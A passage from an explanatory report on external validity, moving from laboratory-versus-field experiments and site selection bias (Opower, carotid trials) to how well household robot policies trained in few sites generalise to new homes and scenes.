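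Anonymity has a similar effect. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. In one experiment with $10, 46 per cent of players gave away at least $3 under ordinary conditions, but only 16 per cent did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, the share of players who gave anything rose from 55 to 88 per cent when the computer screen showed a picture of eyes.

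The evidence on stakes is mixed. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 lowered the median offer from 40 to 20 per cent in one experiment, but raising it from $10 to $40 made no noticeable difference in another.

Context can affect results even when the experimenter does not intend it to, because players bring associations that the experimenter does not control. Players cooperate at very different rates when the same game is called "Community" or "Wall Street". When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, one group, the Orma, noticed that the public goods game resembled the collections they hold for a new school or road, and they gave generously.

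People who volunteer for experiments also differ from those who don't. They tend to be better educated and to want approval more. Some card dealers turned down List's invitation to the laboratory and later sold to his buyers at the show without knowing the buyers were his. These dealers seemed to treat the buyers less fairly than the dealers who had accepted did, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

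### The dispute over matched experiments

The economist Colin Camerer replied that the evidence was more favourable to laboratories. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) summarises his argument. He found general agreement across six close comparisons of laboratory and field, and concluded that no replicated evidence showed that laboratory data fail to match the main features of field data. But his standard of agreement varied. In one comparison the effects had the same sign, in another they were similar in size, and in a third people who were generous in one setting were modestly more generous in the other.

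Coppock and Green applied a single standard to about 80 papers, keeping 12 matched pairs of studies in which researchers had randomly assigned a treatment in both the laboratory and the field and had set out to compare the two. Only two of Camerer's six comparisons qualified. The studies yielded 21 pairs of effects with a rank correlation of 0.73, meaning that treatments with larger effects in the laboratory generally had larger effects in the field. The *Errata* leave this figure unchanged but lower a second estimate, which corrects for measurement noise, from 0.80 to 0.73.

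The paper advises caution. It counted only one of the 17 outcomes in one study, and including all of them would have lowered the rank correlation to 0.56. Some of the pairs were also loosely matched. A study of competition used computer mazes in the laboratory and children's races in the playground, and a study of bribery compared Canadian students with temporary workers in Burkina Faso. No pair changed only the setting while keeping the participants, treatment and measurements the same, so some of the agreement may be luck.

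Selective reporting can also make laboratory and field results seem to agree more than they do. Coppock and Green give a made-up example of eight pairs of experiments in which the correlation between laboratory and field effects is only 0.14. If researchers leave the two most awkward pairs unpublished, the correlation among the other six is 0.76. A robot company could give the same false impression, without falsifying any trials, by publishing results only from the homes where its mock-flat results held up.

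Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested the same people in many games and many real situations. They recruited 363 participants in London, who came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, the participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had helped others. On the second, they played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation for real money.

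The third day's task was a decoy. The researchers paid each participant £30 in a fixed mixture of notes and coins, so that everyone had change, and let them leave one at a time. Outside, each participant met one of five staged situations without knowing that this was the experiment. A man needed help carrying two boxes to the basement, wanted to borrow a phone, or was collecting money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

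Behaviour in the games predicted almost nothing about behaviour outside them. The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and actions in the staged situations, and only one was statistically significant. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two or three. The games were also only weakly related to the questionnaire. Yet most decisions within the games correlated with one another, so a researcher who ran only the games would have found a consistent trait that seemed worth measuring.

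This study's main weakness is its small size. Each situation had only 44 to 73 participants, and half of the game decisions came from only half of the players, so a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The staged situations were also short encounters with strangers and may be noisy measures of generosity.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's results are compatible with those of Coppock and Green, because a treatment can raise everybody's giving in both the laboratory and the field even if the order of the givers is completely different in each. Coppock and Green asked whether a change that affects people's average behaviour in the laboratory also affects it in the field, while Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether the most generous people in one setting are also the most generous in the other.

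### Which places get studied

A study's setting can change what people do. But even a study in a natural setting can give misleading results if the researchers worked at unusual places.

Allcott recounts an example from surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation that treats hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and a record of low mortality could take part. The operation was relatively effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. In 1998, Wennberg and colleagues examined records from a broader group of hospitals and found that mortality was significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at some of these hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice.

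The trials' results were correct for the hospitals that took part but could be wrong for others. To use invented numbers, suppose the operation prevents six deaths or strokes per hundred patients over the following years. It clearly does more good than harm at a hospital where one patient in a hundred dies from the operation itself, but more harm than good at a hospital where seven die, even though the disease and the technique are the same. The trials' entry rules excluded the hospitals where the harm was most likely to outweigh the benefit.

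Such rules had an ethical purpose, but hospitals that host trials are unusual even without them. Allcott compared American hospitals that had hosted at least one registered trial with those that had hosted none. The trial hospitals were larger, did more surgery and had five or six more of the 21 advanced technologies on a standard list. They had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but did worse on some measures of complications, perhaps because they take sicker patients. Allcott found a similar pattern among lenders to the poor: only about 2 per cent of the 1,903 in a global database had worked with researchers on a randomised trial, and these differed from the rest on six of the eight characteristics he checked.

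These comparisons show that the places differ, but not how much the differences distort a prediction. To measure that, researchers need to test the same treatment in a good experiment at each of many sites.

### The Opower trials

The American company Opower sold electricity suppliers a service that posted Home Energy Reports to their customers. Each report was a two-page letter with a chart comparing the household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes, followed by tips for using less. Because it is easy to leave some households off a mailing list, nearly every supplier could run the programme as a randomised trial. By February 2013, there were 111 trials at 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

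The design is unusually good for studying whether results from one site hold at others. The letter hardly varies from site to site, whereas job training varies more. Most households did not know that they were in an experiment, and only about 0.6 per cent opted out in the first year. The trials were also large enough to distinguish real differences between sites from chance. Average first-year savings ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent of electricity use across sites.

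Allcott asked how well someone with data from only the first ten sites could have predicted savings at the next 101. The circumstances were favourable because the ten sites were spread across the country and included 508,000 households in total, and he had information on each household's income, home and energy use. For one prediction, he reweighted the early households so that their average characteristics matched those at the later sites, much like the counter example in the theory section. For the other, he used a linear formula relating savings to the same characteristics.

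The later sites saved 1.26 per cent on average. Reweighting overestimated this by 0.41 percentage points, or about a third, and the linear formula by 0.66 points, or about half. In a national programme, errors of this size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. A site's predicted savings were also uncorrelated with its actual savings, so the predictions could not be used to identify which later sites would save more.

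The linear formula did worse than assuming the later sites would match the early ones. At the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others. Electric heating was three times as common at the later sites, which raised the formula's prediction by about a quarter of a point, but actual savings were lower than at the early sites. Something Allcott had not measured in individual households was reducing savings. Correcting for one known difference between places can move an estimate further from the truth if an unknown difference has the opposite effect.

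He then used summary results from all 111 trials to find out why the early sites were so favourable. One cause was that many suppliers started with the households that used the most electricity, because those households had the most to save, and later extended the programme to others. On average, each new site at the same supplier saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before it.

The kinds of supplier that signed up were another cause. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to buy the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Profit-making suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, or until regulation required them to save energy. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they trusted the supplier less. Large suppliers were more likely to join but seemed to get smaller savings, so the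 effect of size ran in the opposite direction.

Very little of this bias was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get their first ten, starting with people they already knew, and neither side had much idea where the letters would work best. The bias arose because places willing to try something new tend to have other things in common. Even so, the supplier characteristics Allcott could measure accounted for just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect from earlier to later sites. He concludes that a prediction for the whole country might still be biased after 111 trials.

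Before Opower's trials, researchers hung similar neighbour comparisons by hand on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites. Testing a robot in a mock flat, with its engineers in the next room, is more like the experiment in that suburb than the trial at Opower's 111th site.

Careful experiments are still worth running. Allcott also estimated savings without a control group, by comparing households' energy use before and after the letters began. These estimates were so unreliable that a supplier would have learned more from randomised trials at other suppliers than from a before-and-after comparison of its own customers.

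### Choosing where to study

The most direct remedy is to draw the study sites at random from all the places where the programme might run. Across the Opower sites, average savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points (0.45 divided by the square root of ten). The first ten sites missed it by about 0.4 points. Adding more of the early volunteers would have helped little. Allcott shows that using sites in their actual order gave a larger error than random selection until nearly all 111 were in the sample.

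Statistical correction based on site features was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. It helped with more sites, but random selection still did better. Stratified sampling, which divides sites into types and draws at random within each type, reduced the error by about another 6 per cent when there were fewer than 14 sites.

Random selection can fail if the chosen sites refuse. Evaluators of an American job training programme in the 1980s hoped to choose centres at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed to take part. Allcott therefore suggests putting extra effort into recruiting reluctant partners. A robot company could pay hesitant households more to join a trial, rather than filling the places with enthusiasts.

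Gechter and colleagues, whose money-transfer study appeared in the theory section, choose sites by calculation instead. Each possible site is a route that migrant workers take from a home district to a district with jobs. For each proposed set of experiments, they consider the possible results, the decision each result would lead to on every route, and how those decisions would affect families' living standards. They then choose the set that leads to the best decisions on average.

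Predicting the programme's effect on routes without an experiment requires assumptions about how the routes are related. The researchers combine an economic model of why migrants send money home, fitted to their earlier experiment in Bangladesh, with the simpler assumption that the programme has similar effects on routes with similar characteristics. Combining the two limits the error in the predictions if the economic model is wrong.

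Typical sites were the best choice because their results are informative about many other places. Showcase sites were a poor choice because everyone already expects the programme to succeed there, so a success should change no decision. If planners assume that every other place will do as well, they will introduce the programme in places where it costs more than it is worth. Adding sites helped in the calculations, but each one helped less than the one before. With a fixed budget, more sites also mean fewer participants at each, which makes the results less precise.

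Sometimes researchers already suspect how the places they can study differ from the places that matter. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, gives a way to use this suspicion. The researcher names the threat, for instance that the schools willing to join a trial are richer than average, and says how large the difference might be. The method then chooses a set S of sites to solve

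min over S of max over Q of E[(effect in Q − estimate from S)²]

Here Q is any population of sites that the named shift could produce, and E is the average over chance variation in the experiment. For each possible set of sites, the method finds the population in which the estimate would be furthest from the truth, then picks the set with the smallest worst-case error. In practice, it selects sites whose characteristics are close to those of the hypothetical populations. This assumes that sites with similar characteristics have similar effects.

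Bouyamourn tested the method on data from a school experiment in Tennessee and a study of small loans in rural Morocco. He simulated running each programme in poorer schools, or in villages with weaker markets, than those in the study. His method had less bias and smaller average errors than existing ones. But the simulated shifts ran in the direction the method was set up to handle, so we can't tell from these tests how well it works when researchers plan for the wrong shift.

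The assumption that similar places will show similar effects is also more doubtful for robots than for people. A household's savings probably change little if its income rises by 1 per cent, but a gripper may fail completely if a handle is a few millimetres thicker. So two kitchens that look almost identical on a list of characteristics can have very different success rates.

A sophisticated method of choosing sites can also do worse than choosing them at random. In *AExGym*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) split data from seven trials of small loans in different countries into smaller sites. The task was to run experiments at a few sites and then predict whether the loans had a positive or negative effect at the others. They compared random selection with D-optimal design, a standard method that picks the sites whose characteristics will allow the most precise estimate of a linear formula.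 Predictions improved steadily as random selection added sites, but they stopped improving with D-optimal design, which did worse overall.

Wang and colleagues do not establish the reason, but D-optimal design generally favours sites with extreme characteristics, because they give the most precise estimate of a line's slope. This is efficient if the effects follow a line, but otherwise the experimenter learns a lot about unusual sites and little about ordinary ones. The result comes from one dataset and one method, so it does not show that random selection is always better.

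Gechter and colleagues found that randomly chosen sites lead to much worse decisions than well-chosen ones. But they had detailed data from an earlier experiment and a model of why the effects vary, and they judged the choice of sites partly by that same model. Planned selection is worth its extra complexity when researchers have good reason to trust such a model. A company entering homes for the first time usually can't predict which features of a home will make its robot fail, so I expect a random draw within a few broad types of home to be safer. Once the company has learned from early trials what causes failures, it can choose later sites more deliberately.

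### Which lessons apply to robots

Levitt and List contrast people with uranium, which decays the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. A robot policy is closer to uranium in this respect. It has no reputation to protect and no wish to please an experimenter, and higher stakes don't change its movements. An observer affects it only by appearing in its camera images or getting in its way. Differences between laboratory and field that come from human motives therefore don't apply to the policy itself.

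Being watched can change how the people around a robot behave. An operator who knows that investors are watching may straighten a cup before the run, choose an easier starting position or stop an attempt just before it would be recorded as a failure. Staff may also reset the scene more carefully on a test day. Through these habits, scrutiny affects the measured success rate much as it affects a card dealer's honesty. Double-blind drug trials suggest a partial remedy, which is to have people set up the scene and score the attempts without knowing which policy is running or which result the company hopes for.

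The carotid trials are a closer parallel because the outcome depended on skilled people as well as on the technique. A robot supplier may send its best engineers to the first sites to adjust cameras, repair grippers and advise on furniture placement. Later customers get less of this help, and eventually they may get only a manual. A fair test would provide the level of support that ordinary customers will receive.

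Site selection bias can occur even when people don't react to being tested, so it applies most directly to robots. Opower's letters were nearly identical everywhere, as copies of a policy are, yet the results differed by a factor of five. A company that starts with customers who have large, tidy homes and an interest in technology may get results that overstate how well its robots will work elsewhere, as happened with the early electricity suppliers, even if it doesn't deliberately choose easy cases.

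The percentages in these studies do not carry over to robots, so they do not imply that 14 per cent of comparisons between policies will reverse outside the mock flat, or that success rates will fall by a third. People can usually work out how to make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a change of place may affect them less than it affects a policy. Most of the studies also measured the effect of a treatment, while a robot buyer wants to know a success rate, and applying a success rate to a new site requires stronger assumptions.

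Engineers can also do some experiments with robots that psychologists cannot do with people. No two groups of people are identical, and taking part in an experiment changes a person. Engineers can copy a policy exactly and run it a hundred times in each of two rooms, with learning switched off between runs. They can also train two policies that differ only in how many rooms their demonstrations came from, then compare them in a room that is new to both.

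## Robot experiments that vary the number of training sites

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, compared more than a hundred policies trained on different numbers of places, objects and demonstrations. The researchers tested the policies in over 15,000 physical trials, using places and objects that were not in the training data.

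### Thirty-two places

The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, so they could work in many places without a robot. Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad.

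Some earlier studies changed one feature of the scene at a time, such as the colour of the light. The Tsinghua researchers varied whole places instead, because many features change together in real rooms. For each task they recorded three sets of demonstrations: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. From each set they randomly chose 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of the objects, places or object-place pairs, and trained policies on some or all of the matching demonstrations.

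The researchers tested the policies in eight places that did not appear in the training data, using a robot arm mounted on a movable table with its own battery. A tester gave each step of the task up to three points, and a policy's score is the share of the possible points it earned. The tester ran the policies in shuffled order from the same starting positions, without knowing which policy was which.

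These are the scores when both the place and the object were new:

| Training places, each with its own object | Pouring, all demonstrations | Mouse, all demonstrations | Pouring, about 450 demonstrations | Mouse, about 450 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
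| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading about 450 demonstrations over 32 places instead of four raised the mouse score from 0.39 to 0.85. More demonstrations from the same places helped much less. In a further experiment with 16 places and 64 objects, going from 800 demonstrations to 6,400 brought no improvement. The pouring score went from 0.78 to 0.73 and the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63.

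New places were harder for the policies than new objects. Policies trained on eight objects in one place scored over 0.8 with new objects in that place, while policies trained on one object in eight places scored 0.69 and 0.60 in new places. For tasks like these, then, a training centre with one kitchen and many different cups mostly has the less useful kind of variety.

The researchers recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. (The experiments in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) also use 50 demonstrations per place.) They tested this advice on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data from 32 places in one afternoon. In the eight test places, the policies succeeded in 87.5 per cent of towel trials and 90 per cent of charger trials,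 compared with 85 per cent for pouring and 92.5 per cent for the mouse task. Success rates differed widely between some places. Pouring succeeded in all five trials at four of the places, but in only two out of five at another.

### The forecast of 1,191 places

A power law is a relationship in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The researchers found that the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score of 1 roughly follows a power law in the number of places, objects or place-object pairs. They found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations when the places and objects stayed the same. For the mouse task with N pairs, the six scores in the table give

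1 − score ≈ 1.26 × N^(−0.683)

Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62. To reach a score of 0.99, the gap must fall to 0.01, so

N = (1.26 / 0.01)^(1/0.683) ≈ 1,191

when calculated from unrounded values. The researchers published this forecast and left it for later work to test.

The forecast extrapolates to 37 times the largest number of pairs tested, and the six points do not fit the line well. For one pair the formula predicts a gap of 1.26, although no gap can exceed 1. The first doubling reduced the measured gap by only 2 per cent and the last by 62 per cent, while under the formula each doubling reduces it by 38 per cent. Small changes in the data therefore change the forecast a lot. Fitting the line without the 32-pair result raises the forecast to about 9,800 pairs, and fitting it without the one-pair result lowers it to about 500. The 32-pair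 policy lost 19 of a possible 240 points in its 40 trials. If it had lost ten more, the forecast would have been about 2,900 pairs.

The results also depend partly on luck in the choice of training places. Each number of pairs was tested with a single random draw, and a policy trained in one or two rooms depends heavily on which rooms they are. Finally, the formula assumes that the gap can keep shrinking towards zero. If some failures have causes that more places can't fix, such as a gripper too weak for certain bottles, the score will level off before it reaches 0.99. The researchers recognised this possibility but thought that six data points were too few to estimate where the gap would stop shrinking.

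In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the mouse task with different equipment, mainly to check that their phone-based recording tool produces good data. They collected 1,600 demonstrations in 32 places with two sets of objects in each, which gave 64 pairs of place and object set. Performance again improved with variety, and the power-law correlations were −0.96 and −0.88. But they tested in only three places, and 64 pairs is far below 1,191. A strong correlation is also weak evidence for a power law specifically, since the 2024 mouse scores have a correlation of −0.94 despite the bend.

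The finding that more training sites help is better supported than the formula. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), a study of wide-angle cameras on robots, also found that more varied training scenes significantly improve average performance in unseen ones. A company can reasonably conclude from this evidence that it should collect its next 50 demonstrations at a new site, but it can't use the formula to work out how many sites it needs before release.

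### Up to 104 homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, studied household tasks that take a robot several minutes, unlike the short, two-step job of putting a mouse on a mat. Their policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Given an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", the policy first writes a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the cup", and then generates the movements for that step.

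The researchers had about 400 hours of recordings from these wheeled robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. These included lighter robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, many types of robot in laboratories, and images and text from the web.

To measure the effect of the number of homes, Black and colleagues trained versions of the policy on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They adjusted the length of training so that every version trained on the same number of different samples. Any improvement should therefore come from the variety of locations rather than the amount of data. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, on four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each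 version had ten trials per task, and its progress score was the share of points it earned for steps such as picking up a plate. The average score generally rose with the number of locations.

In a second test, the robot had to pick out one named object from five on a kitchen counter. Training in more locations also helped, and the benefit came sooner for familiar kinds of object than for kinds absent from the training data. Each new home adds new household items as well as a new layout, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

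The most informative comparison was with a policy that had training data from the test rooms. Physical Intelligence points out that impressive robot demonstrations are often set up this way. The version trained at 104 locations did about as well without any data from the test rooms, so most of the remaining failures on these tasks probably had causes other than the unfamiliar rooms. A moderate difference between the policies is still possible, though. If scores vary by about 30 percentage points from trial to trial, a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed with 40 trials per policy.

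### Laboratory and web data in place of more homes

Black and colleagues then removed the wider mixture of data. They trained one policy only on wheeled-robot data from the test rooms and another only on the data from all 104 locations. Both did much worse than the policies that had started from the mixture, and the drop was largest for the 104-location policy, which had no data from the test rooms.

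Even the version with three locations had already learned from fixed robot arms in many other homes, so the results show the benefit of adding homes for a policy that already has broad experience. A company that trains a policy from scratch in three mock flats should expect to do worse.

In other comparisons, leaving out either the fixed-arm data from homes or the laboratory data significantly lowered performance in the mock homes, and leaving out both lowered it further. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to average performance on the four tasks, but the policy became much worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. Robots can apparently learn to grasp and place things at sites that look nothing like a home, and can learn to recognize objects, such as a funnel, from photographs.

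The 2024 experiments also depended on outside data, because their policies processed camera images with a network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on pouring demonstrations from 32 places, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

These findings suggest that a Chinese training centre whose rooms do not resemble customers' homes can still produce useful data, as long as other data supply the variety it lacks. But Black and colleagues removed whole categories of data, so we don't know how many hours of laboratory recordings could replace recordings from one more home, or whether adding a tenth mock kitchen to the first nine would help.

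### Three real homes

Black and colleagues also tested the finished policy in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each home. The robot consistently managed the tasks, and they call its performance in the mock rooms "representative of its performance in real homes".

Three homes are enough to rule out complete failure outside rooms that the company furnished, since a policy that worked only in those rooms would almost certainly have failed in these homes. Showing that the average score is the same in both settings would take more homes. If the scores in the three homes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95 per cent margin of error for the average over all homes is about 25 points in either direction (4.3 × 10 / √3). More trials in the same three homes would hardly narrow that margin.

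Three homes are also too few to give a good estimate of how common difficult homes are. Black and colleagues mention unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard for the robot to open. Even if such obstacles made the robot fail in 63 per cent of all homes, a sample of three would still have a 5 per cent chance of including none of those homes (0.37³). Both calculations assume that the researchers drew the homes at random. If they chose homes for convenience, or because the owners were keen, the uncertainty is larger.

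The real-home results cover the sink, the drawer and the laundry basket, but not making the bed. The researchers also excluded some trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other problems. This is reasonable when comparing two policies on the same robot, but a customer will count a breakdown as a failure. Only one policy was tested in the real homes, so the test can't show whether the mock rooms would rank several policies correctly. Trials that run the same policy at many real sites, such as RoboColosseum, are better suited to these questions.

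### Zero-shot performance in late 2026

Physical Intelligence has released several models since π0.5. According to the company's list of releases, π\*0.6 (November 2025) improves through reinforcement learning on real tasks, and a December 2025 project studied how models can learn robot tasks from videos of people. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that follows varied instructions in unseen environments, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that, in one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 per cent success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control on that robot.

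The best recent result for whole tasks in many real homes is the 56 per cent success rate that Figure reported for its Helix 2.5 policy. According to Salvador, the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure's gain from recordings of human behaviour is another case in which data from outside the robot's own training sites made a large difference.

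Success rates can be much higher for short, single actions. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies to pick up objects, open doors and drawers, and close them, using only 23 hours of demonstrations from 424 environments. In unseen places, the policies succeeded on the first try 83 per cent of the time at picking up, 81 per cent at opening and 96 per cent at closing. When a second model checked the result and the robot could try again, the rates rose to 90, 91 and 98 per cent.

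These policies receive a point in space where the gripper should make contact, either from a person who taps on an image or from a vision-language model. When closing doors and drawers, policies given the contact point succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a version that used only camera images. So a company can sometimes improve a policy by giving it better information about the task instead of adding training sites. Cui and colleagues used 424 environments and did not vary that number, so their results do not show how much it contributed to the policies' success.

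They also tested a version of π0.5 further trained on DROID, an open dataset. On a fixed test bench with ten unseen objects, it picked up the right object in 25 per cent of trials, while their own policy reached 81 per cent on the same type of arm. The two systems had different grippers and cameras, so this is not a clean comparison of the policies. Still, it shows that a general model's performance can depend heavily on the robot and the laboratory, so a buyer can't assume that π0.5's results in its maker's mock homes will hold on other equipment.

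High success rates for single actions don't guarantee high success rates for longer jobs. Cui and colleagues' robot finished six of ten attempts to fetch coffee beans from a cabinet. If the steps were independent, their success rates with retries would predict about eight completed jobs (0.91 × 0.90 × 0.98). Most of the failures began when the robot opened the door only partway and the checking model classified this as a success. The robot then hit the door while reaching for the bag. In the separate tests of picking up, no earlier step had left a door partly open in the robot's way.

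### Adapting the policy at the destination

The alternative to zero-shot use is to keep training the policy at the customer's site, as Robotera does. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a similar service in October, in which customers upload their own recordings and receive a fine-tuned model. The company argues that its general models greatly reduce the data needed for a new environment, but selling the service implies that many customers will still need to supply some data.

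Fang and colleagues measured how little data can be enough. Their tool shows the policy's planned path on a phone screen as a row of virtual coins laid over the real scene. A user who sees that the path will miss a block can demonstrate the right movement with a hand-held gripper. A server then adds the correction to the training data and updates the policy within minutes. This resembles the DAgger method from the theory section, except that no robot has to carry out the mistakes. Users can't catch every kind of mistake this way, because the planned path doesn't show whether an object will slip.

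In one experiment, four people worked in four rooms on a task that involves sorting coloured blocks. The starting policy had 25 demonstrations from each room. Twelve corrections per room then raised the score from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. At the pace that Fang and colleagues measured for this task, twelve corrections take about eleven minutes. The researchers also compared corrections from one room with corrections from all four:

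| Corrections added | Score in room 4 | Average score in the other three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12 from room 4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48 from room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 12 from each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The first dozen corrections brought most of the benefit in room 4. Later ones from the same room added little there but helped in the other rooms, presumably because the policy learned something general about the task from them. All four rooms had supplied training data from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the corrected policy would do in a fifth.

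Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this in simulated homes. They started with π0.5, which succeeded on about 30 per cent of their training tasks. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular scene. The policy attempted each task 20 times in each of ten rounds and learned from the results. The researchers then tested it with the same objects in new scenes and with new objects.

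Training on one task improved performance on that task, but it brought at most a modest gain in new scenes and made the policy worse with other objects. As the number of training tasks grew to 144, success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. This gives companies whose robots learn at customers' sites a reason to pool experience from many sites. A robot that learns only in its own home may get better there but lose skills it will need when the owner buys something new, such as a different kind of pan.

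Results also depended on the learning method. The simplest method, which trains the policy further on its own successful attempts, generalised poorly. The better methods use a critic, a second model trained to estimate how likely a movement is to lead to success. The critic can choose the best of 32 movements the policy generates, or guide further training of the policy. Guided training gave the highest scores overall, but it made the policy much worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been at the start. The average score can rise even when the policy gets worse at handling one object, so a supplier should repeat its old tests after every update.

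Korniak and colleagues also found that varying the objects helped more than varying the scenes. Training with more objects improved results with both new objects and new scenes, while more scenes hardly helped with new objects. In the 2024 experiments, new places had been the harder problem. Objects may have mattered more here because π0.5 had already seen many rooms before this training began, whereas a new object may need a different grip. If so, the kind of variety a company should look for depends on what its policy has already learned.

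All of this took place in simulation because physical trials would take so long. The policy made 28,800 attempts across 144 tasks. If each attempt took one minute, a single physical robot would need 20 days of continuous work, not counting resets. A fleet could divide the attempts. It is unknown whether the gains would be as large on physical robots.

A buyer can use a success rate measured after adaptation to estimate how well the robot will perform once somebody has collected data at the site and updated the policy. That rate does not measure the robot's performance on its first day, and it may stop being accurate when the customer moves house or rearranges the kitchen.

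### Which tasks and which places

The experiments cover few tasks. The Tsinghua researchers studied four, each with two or three steps at a table, and avoided opening drawers because a large moving object disrupts the hand-held gripper's tracking. Black and colleagues scored four tidying tasks, all of which appeared in the training data. Korniak and colleagues' main experiments involved only picking things up. None of these experiments shows how many places a robot needs to learn to cook or to work near a toddler, or whether a policy that already performs a hundred tasks needs another 32 places to learn the next one.

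The researchers also chose the places themselves. The 2024 experiments drew places at random from a pool, so it is fairly safe to conclude that more places from that pool led to better scores, but the pool itself was not a random sample of any wider set of places. The hand-held gripper tracks its position using camera images, which fails in dark areas and in front of blank walls. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* therefore advises people to record where there is plenty of visual detail, to add objects or textures if necessary, and to avoid filming anything that moves. A dim hallway with bare walls and a dog in it would be a poor place to record, but a household robot will have to work there. Leaving out such places breaks the overlap condition, and adding more places of the same kind will not fix that.

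The number of sites is also only a rough measure of variety, as with the mock flats furnished from one catalogue. A company could check how much its own training sites add by keeping a random sample of customers' homes out of the training data and measuring how the policy's score in those homes changes with each new site.

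## Experiments that change one feature of the scene at a time

Adding training sites improves a policy, but each new site changes the lighting, surfaces and furniture all at once, so those experiments can't show which differences matter. To find out, researchers keep the policy and the task the same, change one feature of the scene and measure how far the success rate falls. If adding a tablecloth halves the success rate but switching off a lamp makes no difference, a training centre needs many different tablecloths but can leave its lamps alone.

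*RoboSnap* (2026) describes a typical set of tests on a physical robot. The testers make only one change at a time: they move the target object about 10 centimetres, put cubes and fruit on the table, turn off the room light, lay a tablecloth, move the camera, or start the arm from a different pose. *WISE* (2026) also varies the height of the work surface and the wording of the instruction.

If s is the original scene and s′ is the same scene with one feature changed, the result is the fall in success rate, r(s) − r(s′). This difference means little if something else has changed too. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe repeating a shirt-folding test from the same starting positions after their laboratory was reorganised. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the reorganisation, but failed in all eight trials after it. If they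 had also changed the tablecloth that week, they might have attributed the failures to the tablecloth. They advise alternating between policies within one session when comparing them, and the same precaution works for comparing scenes.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a wheeled robot that picks up cans, bottles and snack packets from a counter. Its policy, trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations, succeeded in 91.7 per cent of trials in the original scene. The rate fell to 88.9 per cent with new backgrounds, 83.3 per cent in new lighting, 80.6 per cent with new distractors (objects irrelevant to the task), 52.8 per cent with new table surfaces and 45.8 per cent with new camera angles.

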